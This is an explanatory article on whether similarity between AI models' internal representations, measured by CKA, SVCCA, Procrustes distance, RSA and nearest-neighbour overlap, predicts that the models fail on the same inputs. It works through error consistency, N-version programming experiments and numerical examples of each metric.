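# Whether similarity between AI models' internal representations predicts that they will fail together

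## What independent failure means and what is being compared

People who use AI models at work often ask a second model to check the first. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports research by the company GWI, which found that UK business leaders do this even though they know AI makes mistakes. Of the leaders, 56% had relied on AI output for an important decision and later learned that the output was false or misleading. Software companies now build the practice into their products. GitHub (2026) added an experimental feature to its coding assistant in which a model "from a different AI family" reviews the assistant's plans and work. Such a check is most useful when the two models make mistakes on different inputs, because a second model that makes mistakes on the same inputs as the first tends to approve what the first got wrong.

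The direct way to find out whether two models fail together is to give both the same questions with known answers and count how often they fail on the same ones. That takes labelled data, which may be missing for the cases that worry the user. Another possibility is to compare the intermediate numbers the two networks compute, using similarity measures such as CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes distance and representational similarity analysis. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for such measures ranging from studying how networks learn to designing ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are combined. If low similarity meant that two models fail separately, an assessor could use it to support a diversity claim, meaning that a set of models differs enough that one is likely to work where another fails.

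Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and had several models review them. When the same model reviewed the material twice, both reviews caught 52% of the errors that either caught, compared with 37 to 46% for reviews by two different models. Changing the model therefore changed which errors were found, but repeat reviews by the same model also differed considerably. One review by the model that had produced the material plus one by a strong outside model caught 56.7% of the errors, against 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

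### Joint failure and error consistency

Two models fail independently if knowing that one is wrong on an input does not change the probability that the other is wrong on it. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two models' error rates. Independence then means

P(both wrong) = p₁ × p₂.

Two models whose errors are independent will still sometimes both be wrong on the same input. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the expected rate of joint failure is p₁ × p₂, and only a higher rate is evidence that their errors are positively correlated.

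Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of inputs. If they fail independently, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 1.7% of inputs. In general, two models with the same error rate p and an error correlation of ρ fail together at a rate of p² + ρp(1 − p), which here is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475.

| Outcome on an input | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.3 |
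|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 91.675% |
| Exactly one wrong | 9.5% | 6.65% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 1.675% |

A correlation of 0.3 between the two models' errors makes joint failures nearly seven times as common as they would be under independence. This matters most to someone who relies on the second model as a check, because the second model is then wrong on one in three of the inputs that the first model gets wrong, rather than one in twenty.

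The usual summary of this tendency is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to compare image-recognition networks with one another and with people. They mark each answer simply as right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that independent models with the same accuracies would reach, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The score is an application of Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters:

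error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the example, expected agreement is 0.0025 + 0.9025 = 0.905. Observed agreement, from the right-hand column of the table, is 0.91675 + 0.01675 = 0.9335. The score is 0.0285 / 0.095 = 0.3, the same as the correlation. A score of 0 means the models fail independently, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. The score corrects for chance because raw agreement is almost the same for independent models (90.5%) as for the models in the example (93.35%).

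Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency more intuitively. In their interpretation, the second model copies the first model's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of inputs and otherwise succeeds or fails at random at its own usual rate. If the two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the fraction copied. With 30% copying, the joint failure rate is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 0.25%, again about 1.7%. This interpretation doesn't require either model to have copied the other.

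This reading fails when the accuracies differ, which could mislead someone assessing diversity. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of inputs and the other on 20%, and the weaker model fails on every input that the stronger one gets wrong. The weaker model is useless as a backup. Expected agreement is 0.77 and observed agreement is 0.85, so error consistency is only about 0.35, the highest score possible with these accuracies. Because a middling score can occur even when the weaker model shares all of the stronger model's errors, the joint failure rate has to be reported with it.

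The score is also noisy. In simulations, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test inputs, and wider for models close to perfect accuracy. This is because the score can depend on a handful of inputs. Among 400 inputs, two models with 5% error rates would both fail on about one if their failures were independent, and on six or seven if the correlation were 0.3.

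Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gave. Suppose two models read the total from an invoice, and the correct total is 480. If one answers 450 and the other 840, this counts as a joint failure, just as it would if both had answered 450. But a person comparing the answers would see a disagreement in the first case and have a reason to look again, whereas the matching answers in the second would give no warning. If the second model is only a fallback and nobody compares answers, the two cases are equally bad. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. On one leaderboard, when two language models both err, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, according to an analysis by Kim and colleagues that Song cites.

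Behavioural agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same output, is a separate quantity because it includes the answers both models get right. In the worked example, it must lie between 91.7%, if the models never give the same wrong answer, and 93.4%, if they always do when both fail. Under independence, the range is 90.25% to 90.5%. Klabunde and colleagues note that two very accurate models cannot disagree much, whatever the pattern of their errors. High agreement may therefore mean little more than that both models are good at the task.

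### Why separately built systems fail together

Errors can coincide even when the systems and their makers have had no contact, because some inputs are harder than others for every system. Suppose that 15% of inputs are hard, that each model independently gets a random third of the hard ones wrong, and that both get all the easy ones right. Each model then errs on 5% of inputs, and both err on 15% × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 1.7%, the same figure as with the correlation of 0.3 above. The models' errors are independent within the hard inputs and become correlated only when the hard and easy inputs are pooled.

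The same point holds generally. Let q(x) be the probability that a model from some given development process is wrong on input x. Two models that come separately out of that process are both wrong on x with probability q(x)², and over all inputs

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

The first term on the right is the rate under independence. The second is the excess, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. For two different processes, with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the excess is the covariance of q₁ and q₂ across inputs. It can be zero or negative if the inputs that are hard for one are not the ones hard for the other. A claim of diversity requires the hard inputs to differ in this way, and having different makers, names and designs does not guarantee that they do.

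Eckhardt and Lee developed a theory for ordinary software that predicts shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises the reasons. Every team works from the same specification, which is finite and sometimes ambiguous, and programmers with the same training or reference books tend to misread it in the same way. Something similar seems to happen with neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard image-recognition networks of various architectures and found that the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. All sixteen had learned from the same image collection, ImageNet, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of shared training data from the effect of some images being difficult for all the networks.

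Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority output. The case for it assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a classic 1986 experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write a program for a simulated anti-missile system without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and none failed on more than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the paper's test statistic implies that about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Four of the programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves,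 which can give wrong results at limited numerical precision. Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five agent systems and three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the initial tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. The most common shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Both experiments used only one programming problem, and both counted a program as failing if any of its 241 output values was wrong, so programs that failed together did not necessarily produce the same wrong output.

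Why programs fail on the same input matters to anyone who hopes to predict such failures from a system's internals, because the prediction has to rest on some internal trace of what makes inputs hard for the systems. Knight and Leveson thought the reason did not matter operationally.

### Representations and outputs

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list, which becomes the input to the next layer. Each position in the new list is called a unit. A representation is the list that a layer produces for an input. Over n inputs, a layer with d units produces an n-by-d matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit. The readout is the part of the network that turns a representation into an output. For the last hidden layer of an image classifier, the readout may be a single step that converts the d numbers into one score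 per category.

Klabunde and colleagues divide comparisons between networks into two kinds. Representational similarity is measured by giving two networks the same inputs and using a metric to score the resulting pair of intermediate matrices. Functional similarity concerns the networks' outputs, and its simplest form is behavioural agreement. Someone with only a model's inputs and outputs can often measure functional similarity. Measuring representational similarity requires access to the intermediate matrices, which companies that sell a model as an online service may not provide.

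Comparing internal representations also raises a problem that comparing outputs does not. A classifier's outputs have fixed meanings, so if two classifiers use the same column for the "dog" score, those scores can be compared directly. Units inside a network have no such labels. The seventeenth unit of one network need not correspond to the seventeenth unit of another, even if both learned the same task from the same data.

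For example, a network with two units might produce the values (3, 1) for a photograph of a dog and (1, 4) for a photograph of a cat, with a readout that answers "dog" whenever the first value is larger. A second network produces (1, 3) and (4, 1), and its readout answers "dog" whenever the second value is larger. The second representation is the first with the two values swapped, and the networks give the same answers, but a number-by-number comparison would show a large difference between them. A useful metric should therefore not depend on the order of the units, and most don't. A change that doesn't affect a metric's score is called an invariance of the metric. Common examples are reordering the units, rotating the whole set of points, and multiplying every value by the same number.

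This tolerance becomes a problem when a representational metric is applied to outputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a metric which ignores column order would treat a model that is certain of one category as equivalent to a model that is certain of another. The readout can cause the same problem. Attaching the second network's readout to the first network's representation flips every answer, so the representations are identical but the behavioural agreement is zero. Training is unlikely to produce such a readout on a task the network has learned well, so the example shows that this mismatch is possible, not that it is common.

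In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general expect representational and behavioural similarity scores to correlate. They argue that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But networks that behave alike may still have different representations, because there can be more than one way to reach the same answer. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that follow different procedures but always return the same list. A high representational score doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either, since the metric's invariances may hide a difference that matters.

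They also warn that two models may agree closely on a test set because it is easy, then disagree on unfamiliar material. The choice of inputs matters at least as much for representational scores, which don't take into account which answers were correct. In the worked example, both models fail on 1.7% of the inputs, so a score that weights all comparison inputs equally mostly reflects the other 98%.

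## How RSA, SVCCA, Procrustes distance and CKA are computed

All of these metrics start from two matrices, X and Y, which hold two networks' representations of the same n inputs. Each matrix comes from one layer of its network, so users have to choose which layers to compare.

The metrics differ mainly in their invariances. Besides reordering, rotation and uniform scaling, Klabunde and colleagues list three changes that may leave a metric's value unchanged. A translation adds a fixed amount to a unit's value for every input. An invertible linear transformation can stretch the units by different amounts and mix them together, as long as another linear transformation could undo the change. An affine transformation is a linear transformation plus a translation. Rotation, which here includes reflection, preserves the distances between inputs, but an invertible linear transformation can change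 them, for example by turning a square into a long, thin parallelogram.

A small example shows how much this matters. Two models, each with two units, represent four inputs as follows.

| Input | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) |

Model X puts the inputs at the corners of a square, and model Y puts them at the corners of a rectangle three times as long as it is wide. For every input, the activation of Y's first unit is three times that of X's first unit, and the activations of their second units are equal.

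A linear readout, which multiplies each unit by a weight and adds up the results, can cancel this difference. Suppose the sign of the readout's score decides each model's answer, and X's readout has weights 1 and 2. Its scores for the four inputs are 3, −1, 1 and −3. A readout on Y with weights 1/3 and 2 produces the same scores, so the two models give the same answers. But if Y's readout also had weights 1 and 2, its scores would be 5, 1, −1 and −5, and the models would disagree on inputs 2 and 3. Each metric in this section gives the same result in both cases because none of them uses the readout.

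### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity. A unit in a model has no obvious counterpart among the cells or scanner measurements in a recording, and comparisons between people, species and types of recording raise the same problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, therefore described each system by how differently it responds to each pair of inputs, and then compared the descriptions.

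The first step is to compute a dissimilarity for every pair of rows in X. These values fill an n-by-n table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. The table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so it holds n(n − 1)/2 distinct values: 6 for four inputs, 499,500 for a thousand. The second step does the same for Y. The third step compares the two lists of values:

RSA(X, Y) = correlation between X's list of dissimilarities and Y's list.

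RSA is a family of metrics, because the user chooses both the dissimilarity measure and the type of correlation. A guide from MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, defines dissimilarity as 1 minus the correlation between two response patterns, which gives 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) reports that RSA traditionally compares the lists of dissimilarities using Spearman's rank correlation. This depends only on the order of the values, whereas the more familiar Pearson correlation also depends on their sizes.

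The correlation-based dissimilarity does not work in the example, because a pattern such as (1, 1) has no variation between units to correlate. Ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance does work:

| Pairs of inputs | Distance in X | Distance in Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 2.83 | 6.32 |

The Pearson correlation between the two lists of six distances is about 0.56. The Spearman correlation is about 0.87, because the largest distances in both models are along the diagonals and the order differs only where X has ties. A report of an RSA score therefore needs to state both choices.

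With Euclidean distances, RSA is invariant to reordering, rotation, translation and uniform scaling. With correlation-based dissimilarity, it is not invariant to rotation in general. It also ignores how strongly the network responds to an input overall, because correlation removes each pattern's average and spread. Two faint, nearly identical responses can therefore count as very different if their small variations are unrelated.

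### SVCCA and projection weighting

Two networks may hold the same information in different combinations of units. Li and colleagues had looked for individual units that matched across networks, whereas Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, looked for matching combinations. In one demonstration, they trained two small networks on the same task from different random starting weights. The most active units in the two networks behaved quite differently across the inputs, but the best-matched combinations of units were almost identical, apart from some reversed signs. The researchers also used the method to compare one network at different stages of training.

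A weighted combination of units is a direction in the representation and, like a single unit, has one value per input. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) has three steps.

1. Singular value decomposition splits each representation into uncorrelated directions and orders them by how much they vary across the inputs. SVCCA keeps the strongest directions, enough to account for 99% of the variance, and drops the rest.
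2. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method, finds one direction in X and one in Y whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. The strength of this match is ρ₁. CCA then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, with correlation ρ₂, and continues until the smaller representation has no directions left.
3. The score is the average of these correlations:

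SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m,

where m is the number of directions kept in the smaller representation.

Raghu and colleagues use a hypothetical case to explain why SVCCA first drops weak directions. Representation A has 50 useful directions, B has the same 50 plus 150 directions of noise, and C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful directions. CCA alone gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, even though A captures everything useful in B but only part of what is useful in C. Dropping weak directions removes the noise from B, if the noise is weak. They also found that an image classifier was nearly as accurate using only the 25 best-matched directions of a 512-unit layer as using the whole layer, which suggests that much of a layer is dispensable.

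In the worked example, X's two directions each carry half of its variance, and Y's carry 90% and 10%, so the 99% threshold keeps both directions in both models. X's first unit has the values 1, 1, −1, −1 across the inputs and Y's has 3, 3, −3, −3, so the two correlate perfectly. The second units do too, so CCA and SVCCA both give the maximum score of 1.

If Y's first unit were another ten times larger, its second unit would carry only about 0.1% of the variance and SVCCA would drop it. The score would remain 1, because it averages over the smaller set of directions and Y's one remaining direction has a perfect match in X. This assumes the 99% threshold applies to variance, as the paper's main text says. The appendix instead adds up singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, and under that rule SVCCA would keep the second unit.

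CCA is invariant to every invertible affine transformation. The argument for this invariance is that a layer's values usually pass through a linear step next, which could undo any invertible linear change without altering what the network computes. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that SVCCA is invariant to such a change only if the same set of directions stays above the threshold. SVCCA is always invariant to rotation and uniform scaling.

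In networks that apply the same units at many positions in an image, the user must also decide how to treat the positions. Raghu and colleagues describe two options. Counting each position as a separate input gives many rows and few columns, while counting each unit at each position as a separate unit gives few rows and very many columns.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected to the plain average in the third step. They followed networks through training and found that many of the canonical correlations were still changing after the networks' performance had settled. They inferred that the directions involved were mostly noise that the networks did not need. An average that counts these directions equally will tend to understate how similar two networks are. Their variant, projection-weighted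 CCA (PWCCA), gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original representation:

PWCCA(X, Y) = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …).

The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the dot products between the i-th matched direction in X, scaled to length 1, and each of X's units. Each dot product multiplies the direction's value by the unit's value on every input and adds up the results. On artificial data with a known shared part and varying amounts of noise, the weighted average was more stable than SVCCA, which did better than the plain CCA average.

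PWCCA(X, Y) and PWCCA(Y, X) can differ because the weights come from X alone. Rotating X can also change the score, because the absolute values depend on how the units line up with the matched directions. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the dot products and the correlations turns PWCCA into ordinary linear regression, where the score is the share of X's variance that Y can predict.

### Procrustes distance

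Procrustes distance measures how closely one set of points fits over another after the best possible rotation. It comes from statistical shape analysis, which studies shapes regardless of their position and orientation. In 2017, Smith and colleagues used the same kind of alignment to match word representations across languages, and it did better than CCA.

The calculation begins by subtracting each unit's average, so that both sets of points have their centre at zero. Users who want to disregard overall size also divide each matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖X‖. The distance is then what remains after the best rotation Q:

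d²(X, Y) = smallest possible value of ‖X − YQ‖².

No trial and error is necessary, because the answer depends on a single matrix, YᵀX. Each entry of this matrix belongs to one unit of Y and one unit of X, and it is the sum over all inputs of the product of their values. Apart from a constant factor, it is the cross-covariance of the two representations. Singular value decomposition gives it a list of singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, each of which measures the strength of one pattern that the two representations share. The distance is

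d²(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

On normalised data the first two terms are both 1, so d² runs from 0 for identical shapes to 2 for representations that share nothing.

In the example, the averages are already zero. YᵀX has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 12 and 4. The norms are √8 for X and √40 for Y. After normalisation, the singular values add up to 16 / √320, or about 0.894, and the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.894, or about 0.21. The square and the rectangle already line up, so no rotation is needed, and the distance comes entirely from their different proportions.

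The formula requires both layers to have the same number of units. If they don't, Williams and colleagues suggest adding columns of zeros to the smaller matrix or reducing the larger one to its top principal components.

Procrustes distance (d, not its square) also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two models is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If models A and B are both close to C, they must be fairly close to each other. Williams and colleagues note that the usual scores from CCA, RSA and CKA do not guarantee this, which makes it harder to sort a large collection of models into groups. An assessor who selects several models for their diversity could have the same problem.

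If both representations are first rescaled so that all their directions have equal variance, an angle-based version of Procrustes distance gives the same information as the average canonical correlation from CCA. Partial rescaling gives a range of metrics between Procrustes distance and CCA. The choice between the two therefore depends largely on whether the comparison should take into account how much variance each direction has.

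### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity metric should not be invariant to all invertible linear transformations, partly because such a metric is uninformative when there are too few inputs. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an invertible linear transformation can generally turn its representation of those inputs into any other. The metric then gives every pair of such layers the same score. For two layers with 4,096 units each and only 1,000 inputs, CCA, which has this invariance, would normally report a perfect match whatever the networks had learned.

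They also argued that training depends on how strong each direction is. Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to learn first from the directions that vary most, so stretching a direction can change what a network later learns. When they trained networks of the same design from different random starts, the strongest directions looked similar across networks. A measure that is invariant to stretching would discard this shared structure.

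Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares pairs of inputs, as RSA does. After subtracting each unit's average, it takes the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which is large when the network represents the two inputs by strong and similar patterns. The results form an n-by-n table called a Gram matrix. CKA does the same for Y, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the norms of the two tables. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes the result as essentially a measure of the angle between the two Gram matrices. With plain dot products the metric is linear CKA, and an equivalent formula avoids building the n-by-n tables:

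CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

In the example, the first row of X's Gram matrix is 2, 0, 0, −2 and the first row of Y's is 10, 8, −8, −10. Both models represent input 4 as the opposite of input 1, but Y represents input 2 as very similar to input 1, while X represents the two as unrelated. The formula gives (12² + 4²) / (√32 × √1312), or about 0.78.

Linear CKA is invariant to reordering, rotation, translation and uniform scaling, but not to all invertible linear transformations. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity between two inputs, called a kernel. The most common alternative, the RBF kernel, declines towards zero as the distance between the inputs grows, at a rate the user sets. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF kernel gave results similar to linear CKA in most of their experiments.

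CKA and RSA are closely related. A table of squared Euclidean distances contains the same information as a centred Gram matrix, and the cosine similarity between two such tables, suitably centred, is exactly linear CKA. The remaining differences come from the choice of dissimilarity and correlation.

### How much the strongest directions count

Procrustes distance and CKA both depend on the singular values of YᵀX, but Procrustes distance adds them up and CKA adds up their squares. In the example, the singular values are 12 and 4. The larger one contributes 12 of 16 to the Procrustes sum, or 75%, and 144 of 160 to the CKA sum, or 90%. If the singular values had a ratio of ten to one, the shares would be about 91% and 99%. The more uneven the singular values are, the more the CKA score depends on the largest few.

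Kornblith and colleagues write linear CKA as a sum over all pairs of directions, one from each network, with each match weighted in proportion to the variance of both directions. Their formula for CCA has no such weights. SVCCA is in between, because it drops the weakest directions and treats the others equally. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used both SVCCA and CKA on thousands of small networks and found that the two gave similar groupings by network design, so the different weighting does not always change the conclusion.

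However, it can completely change the conclusion. Suppose a model Z represents the four inputs as (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). Its first unit is identical to Y's first unit, but its second is uncorrelated with every unit in Y. Another model, W, represents the inputs as (3, 1), (−3, −1), (−3, 1) and (3, −1). Its second, weaker unit is identical to Y's second unit, but its first is uncorrelated with every unit in Y. The table compares each model with Y.

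| Model compared with Y | What it shares with Y | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Both patterns, in different proportions | 1 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Z | Only the strong pattern | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| W | Only the weak pattern | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1.80 | −0.61 |

SVCCA gives Z and W the same score, a behaviour that Kornblith and colleagues criticised. Projection weighting gives Z 0.75 and W 0.25. CKA separates them much more, but it also gives Z a much higher similarity to Y than it gives X, even though a linear readout could recover all of Y from X and only half of it from Z. If the readouts of Y and Z both used only the sign of the second unit, the two models would give opposite answers on inputs 3 and 4 despite a CKA score of 0.99. Procrustes distance puts X and Z almost equally far from Y.

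CKA's emphasis on strong directions is a fault if the information that matters is in weak ones. If two networks classify most inputs using their strongest directions, differences in weak directions may be harmless noise. But an assessment of joint failure concerns a small share of inputs, and the features that cause errors on those inputs may not be among the strongest.

The strength of a direction also depends on how many units carry it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating features changes their weight in linear CKA, just as rescaling them does. In the example, a version of X with nine copies of its first unit has the same Gram matrix as Y. This version therefore has a CKA of 1 with Y but only 0.78 with the original X, although copying a unit adds no information.

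### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues had no independent measure of how similar two representations are, so they proposed a sanity check for similarity metrics. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, then using only the representations, a good metric should rate each layer in one network as most similar to the same-numbered layer in the other.

They trained ten small image classifiers of identical design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. For each layer of each network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often it was the layer in the same position. They excluded the final layer of category scores, leaving nine layers, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

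| Metric | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with the RBF kernel | 80.6% to 99.3%, depending on its setting |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, average of squared correlations | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |

SVCCA did about as well as guessing when the score was the average correlation, as Raghu and colleagues had defined it, and changing the 99% threshold did not help. This agreed with their earlier comparison of two networks with different random starts, in which SVCCA had found similar first and last layers but different middle ones. Such findings had suggested that networks trained from different starts had little in common in their middle layers. CKA's near-perfect score suggested instead that the earlier metrics had missed structure the networks shared. CKA also found a sensible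 correspondence between the layers of networks with different designs, while the other metrics in the comparison did not.

CKA's advantage was much smaller when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test with ten translation models built as Transformers, the design behind today's language models. These models have layers of equal width, and the comparison used their representations of 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). All the metrics passed, including SVCCA, which had failed on the image classifiers. The researchers read the representations at four points within each layer. Depending on the point, linear CKA found the corresponding layer 74% to 96% of the time, and SVCCA 76% to 91%. At one point, PWCCA reached 96% and linear CKA 86%.

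The test also measured only whether a metric finds structure that networks of the same design share at the same depth. It did not include Procrustes distance or RSA. Because it did not examine which images the networks got wrong, success on it is no evidence that a metric can predict joint failure. Later researchers compared the metrics with behaviour directly.

CKA nevertheless became the usual choice. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, called it the community's standard measure of representational similarity. They listed invariance to rotation and uniform scaling among its advantages over SVCCA, but according to Kornblith and colleagues' analysis, SVCCA is also invariant to both. SVCCA ignores the relative strength of the directions that pass its threshold, whereas CKA takes it into account.

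### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The metrics so far take account of the whole arrangement of inputs, including pairs that are far apart. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap considers only which inputs are close together. For each input, it finds the k inputs with the most similar representations in X and the k with the most similar representations in Y, and counts how many are on both lists. The score is the average share in common:

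overlap(X, Y) = average over inputs of (number of neighbours on both lists) / k.

A score of 1 means that every input has the same k neighbours in both networks. If the neighbours in the two networks are unrelated, the expected score is k / (n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand inputs.

In the worked example, input 1 has inputs 2 and 3 as its two nearest neighbours in both X and Y. The other inputs' two nearest neighbours also match, so the overlap at k = 2 is 1. At k = 1 the score is not well defined, because inputs 2 and 3 are equally close to input 1 in X. The choice of k can matter even without ties. For example, models Y and Z agree completely at k = 1 but share only half their neighbours at k = 2.

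*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, includes a close variant, the k-NN Jaccard similarity. It divides the number of common neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across both lists, so its values are lower. If each list has ten inputs and five are on both, the overlap is 5/10 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even with the same k. Another variant, rank similarity, also accounts for the order of the common neighbours.

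Any change that preserves every input's list of neighbours leaves the overlap unchanged. With Euclidean distance, this includes rotation, translation, uniform scaling and sometimes uneven stretching, as between X and Y. Two networks can therefore have a high overlap even if they arrange large groups of inputs quite differently, as long as the neighbours within each group are the same.

The table below assumes centred data for SVCCA, PWCCA, Procrustes distance and CKA, and normalised data for Procrustes distance.

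| Metric | Changes that leave the score the same | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation | Reordering, rotation, translation, uniform scaling | The average size and overall spread of the distances |
| RSA with correlation-based dissimilarity and Spearman correlation | Reordering, uniform scaling, and separate rescaling of each input's pattern | How strongly the network responds to each input; the sizes of dissimilarities beyond their order |
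| SVCCA | Reordering, rotation, translation, uniform scaling; other invertible linear changes if they leave the kept directions the same | The relative strength of the kept directions; everything in the dropped ones |
| PWCCA | Reordering, translation and uniform scaling of either representation; any invertible linear change to the second | The relative strength of directions in the second representation |
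| Procrustes distance | Reordering, rotation, translation, uniform scaling | Overall position, orientation and size |
| Linear CKA | Reordering, rotation, translation, uniform scaling | Overall position, orientation and size; in practice, most differences in weak directions |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with Euclidean distance | Any change that preserves each input's k nearest neighbours | The distances themselves, and how inputs outside each other's neighbourhoods are arranged |

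## The case for judging diversity from inside the models

A test of outputs covers only the inputs that someone thought to try. Suppose an assessor gives two models 1,000 questions and finds no joint failures. At 95% confidence, the true rate of joint failure could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 joint failures in a million queries. That limit holds only if the queries resemble the test questions, so the test provides little evidence about how the models will perform if users later bring a kind of document that it left out.

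Comparing models' internal structure might reveal a shared weakness before they fail together. Suppose two image classifiers have both learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them. Every cow in the test set stands in a field, so both models pass. An assessor who found that both models represent cows and meadows in nearly the same way could predict that both would struggle with a cow on a beach, even without a photograph of one to test them on. Similarly, an engineer who finds the same type of valve in a pump and its backup knows that one defect could stop both, even if neither has ever failed.

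The broad version of this argument applies to whole representations. It has four steps:

1. Models trained on overlapping data for overlapping tasks develop similar representations.
2. Models with similar representations use similar mechanisms to reach their answers.
3. Models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, including on inputs nobody has tested.
4. Developers train leading models on overlapping data for overlapping tasks, so these models will tend to fail together.

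In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note that the training data for GPT, Llama and PaLM overlaps, since their developers all used parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, along with Wikipedia and books. They worry that models that converge on similar representations could make the same errors, and they cite ensembles as one application that needs models to differ.

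### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for convergence. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and models trained on enough of them recover the structure of the world that produced them.

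Their first piece of evidence comes from 78 vision models with various designs, objectives and training sets. They grouped the models by performance on a collection of visual tasks and measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places. The groups that could do more of the tasks had more similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that larger networks resembled each other more than smaller ones did.

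The second piece of evidence compares language models with vision models. Because the two cannot take the same inputs, Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, they compared the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model with the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. These neighbours matched more closely when the language model was better at predicting text. Language models that matched one vision model, DINOv2, more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

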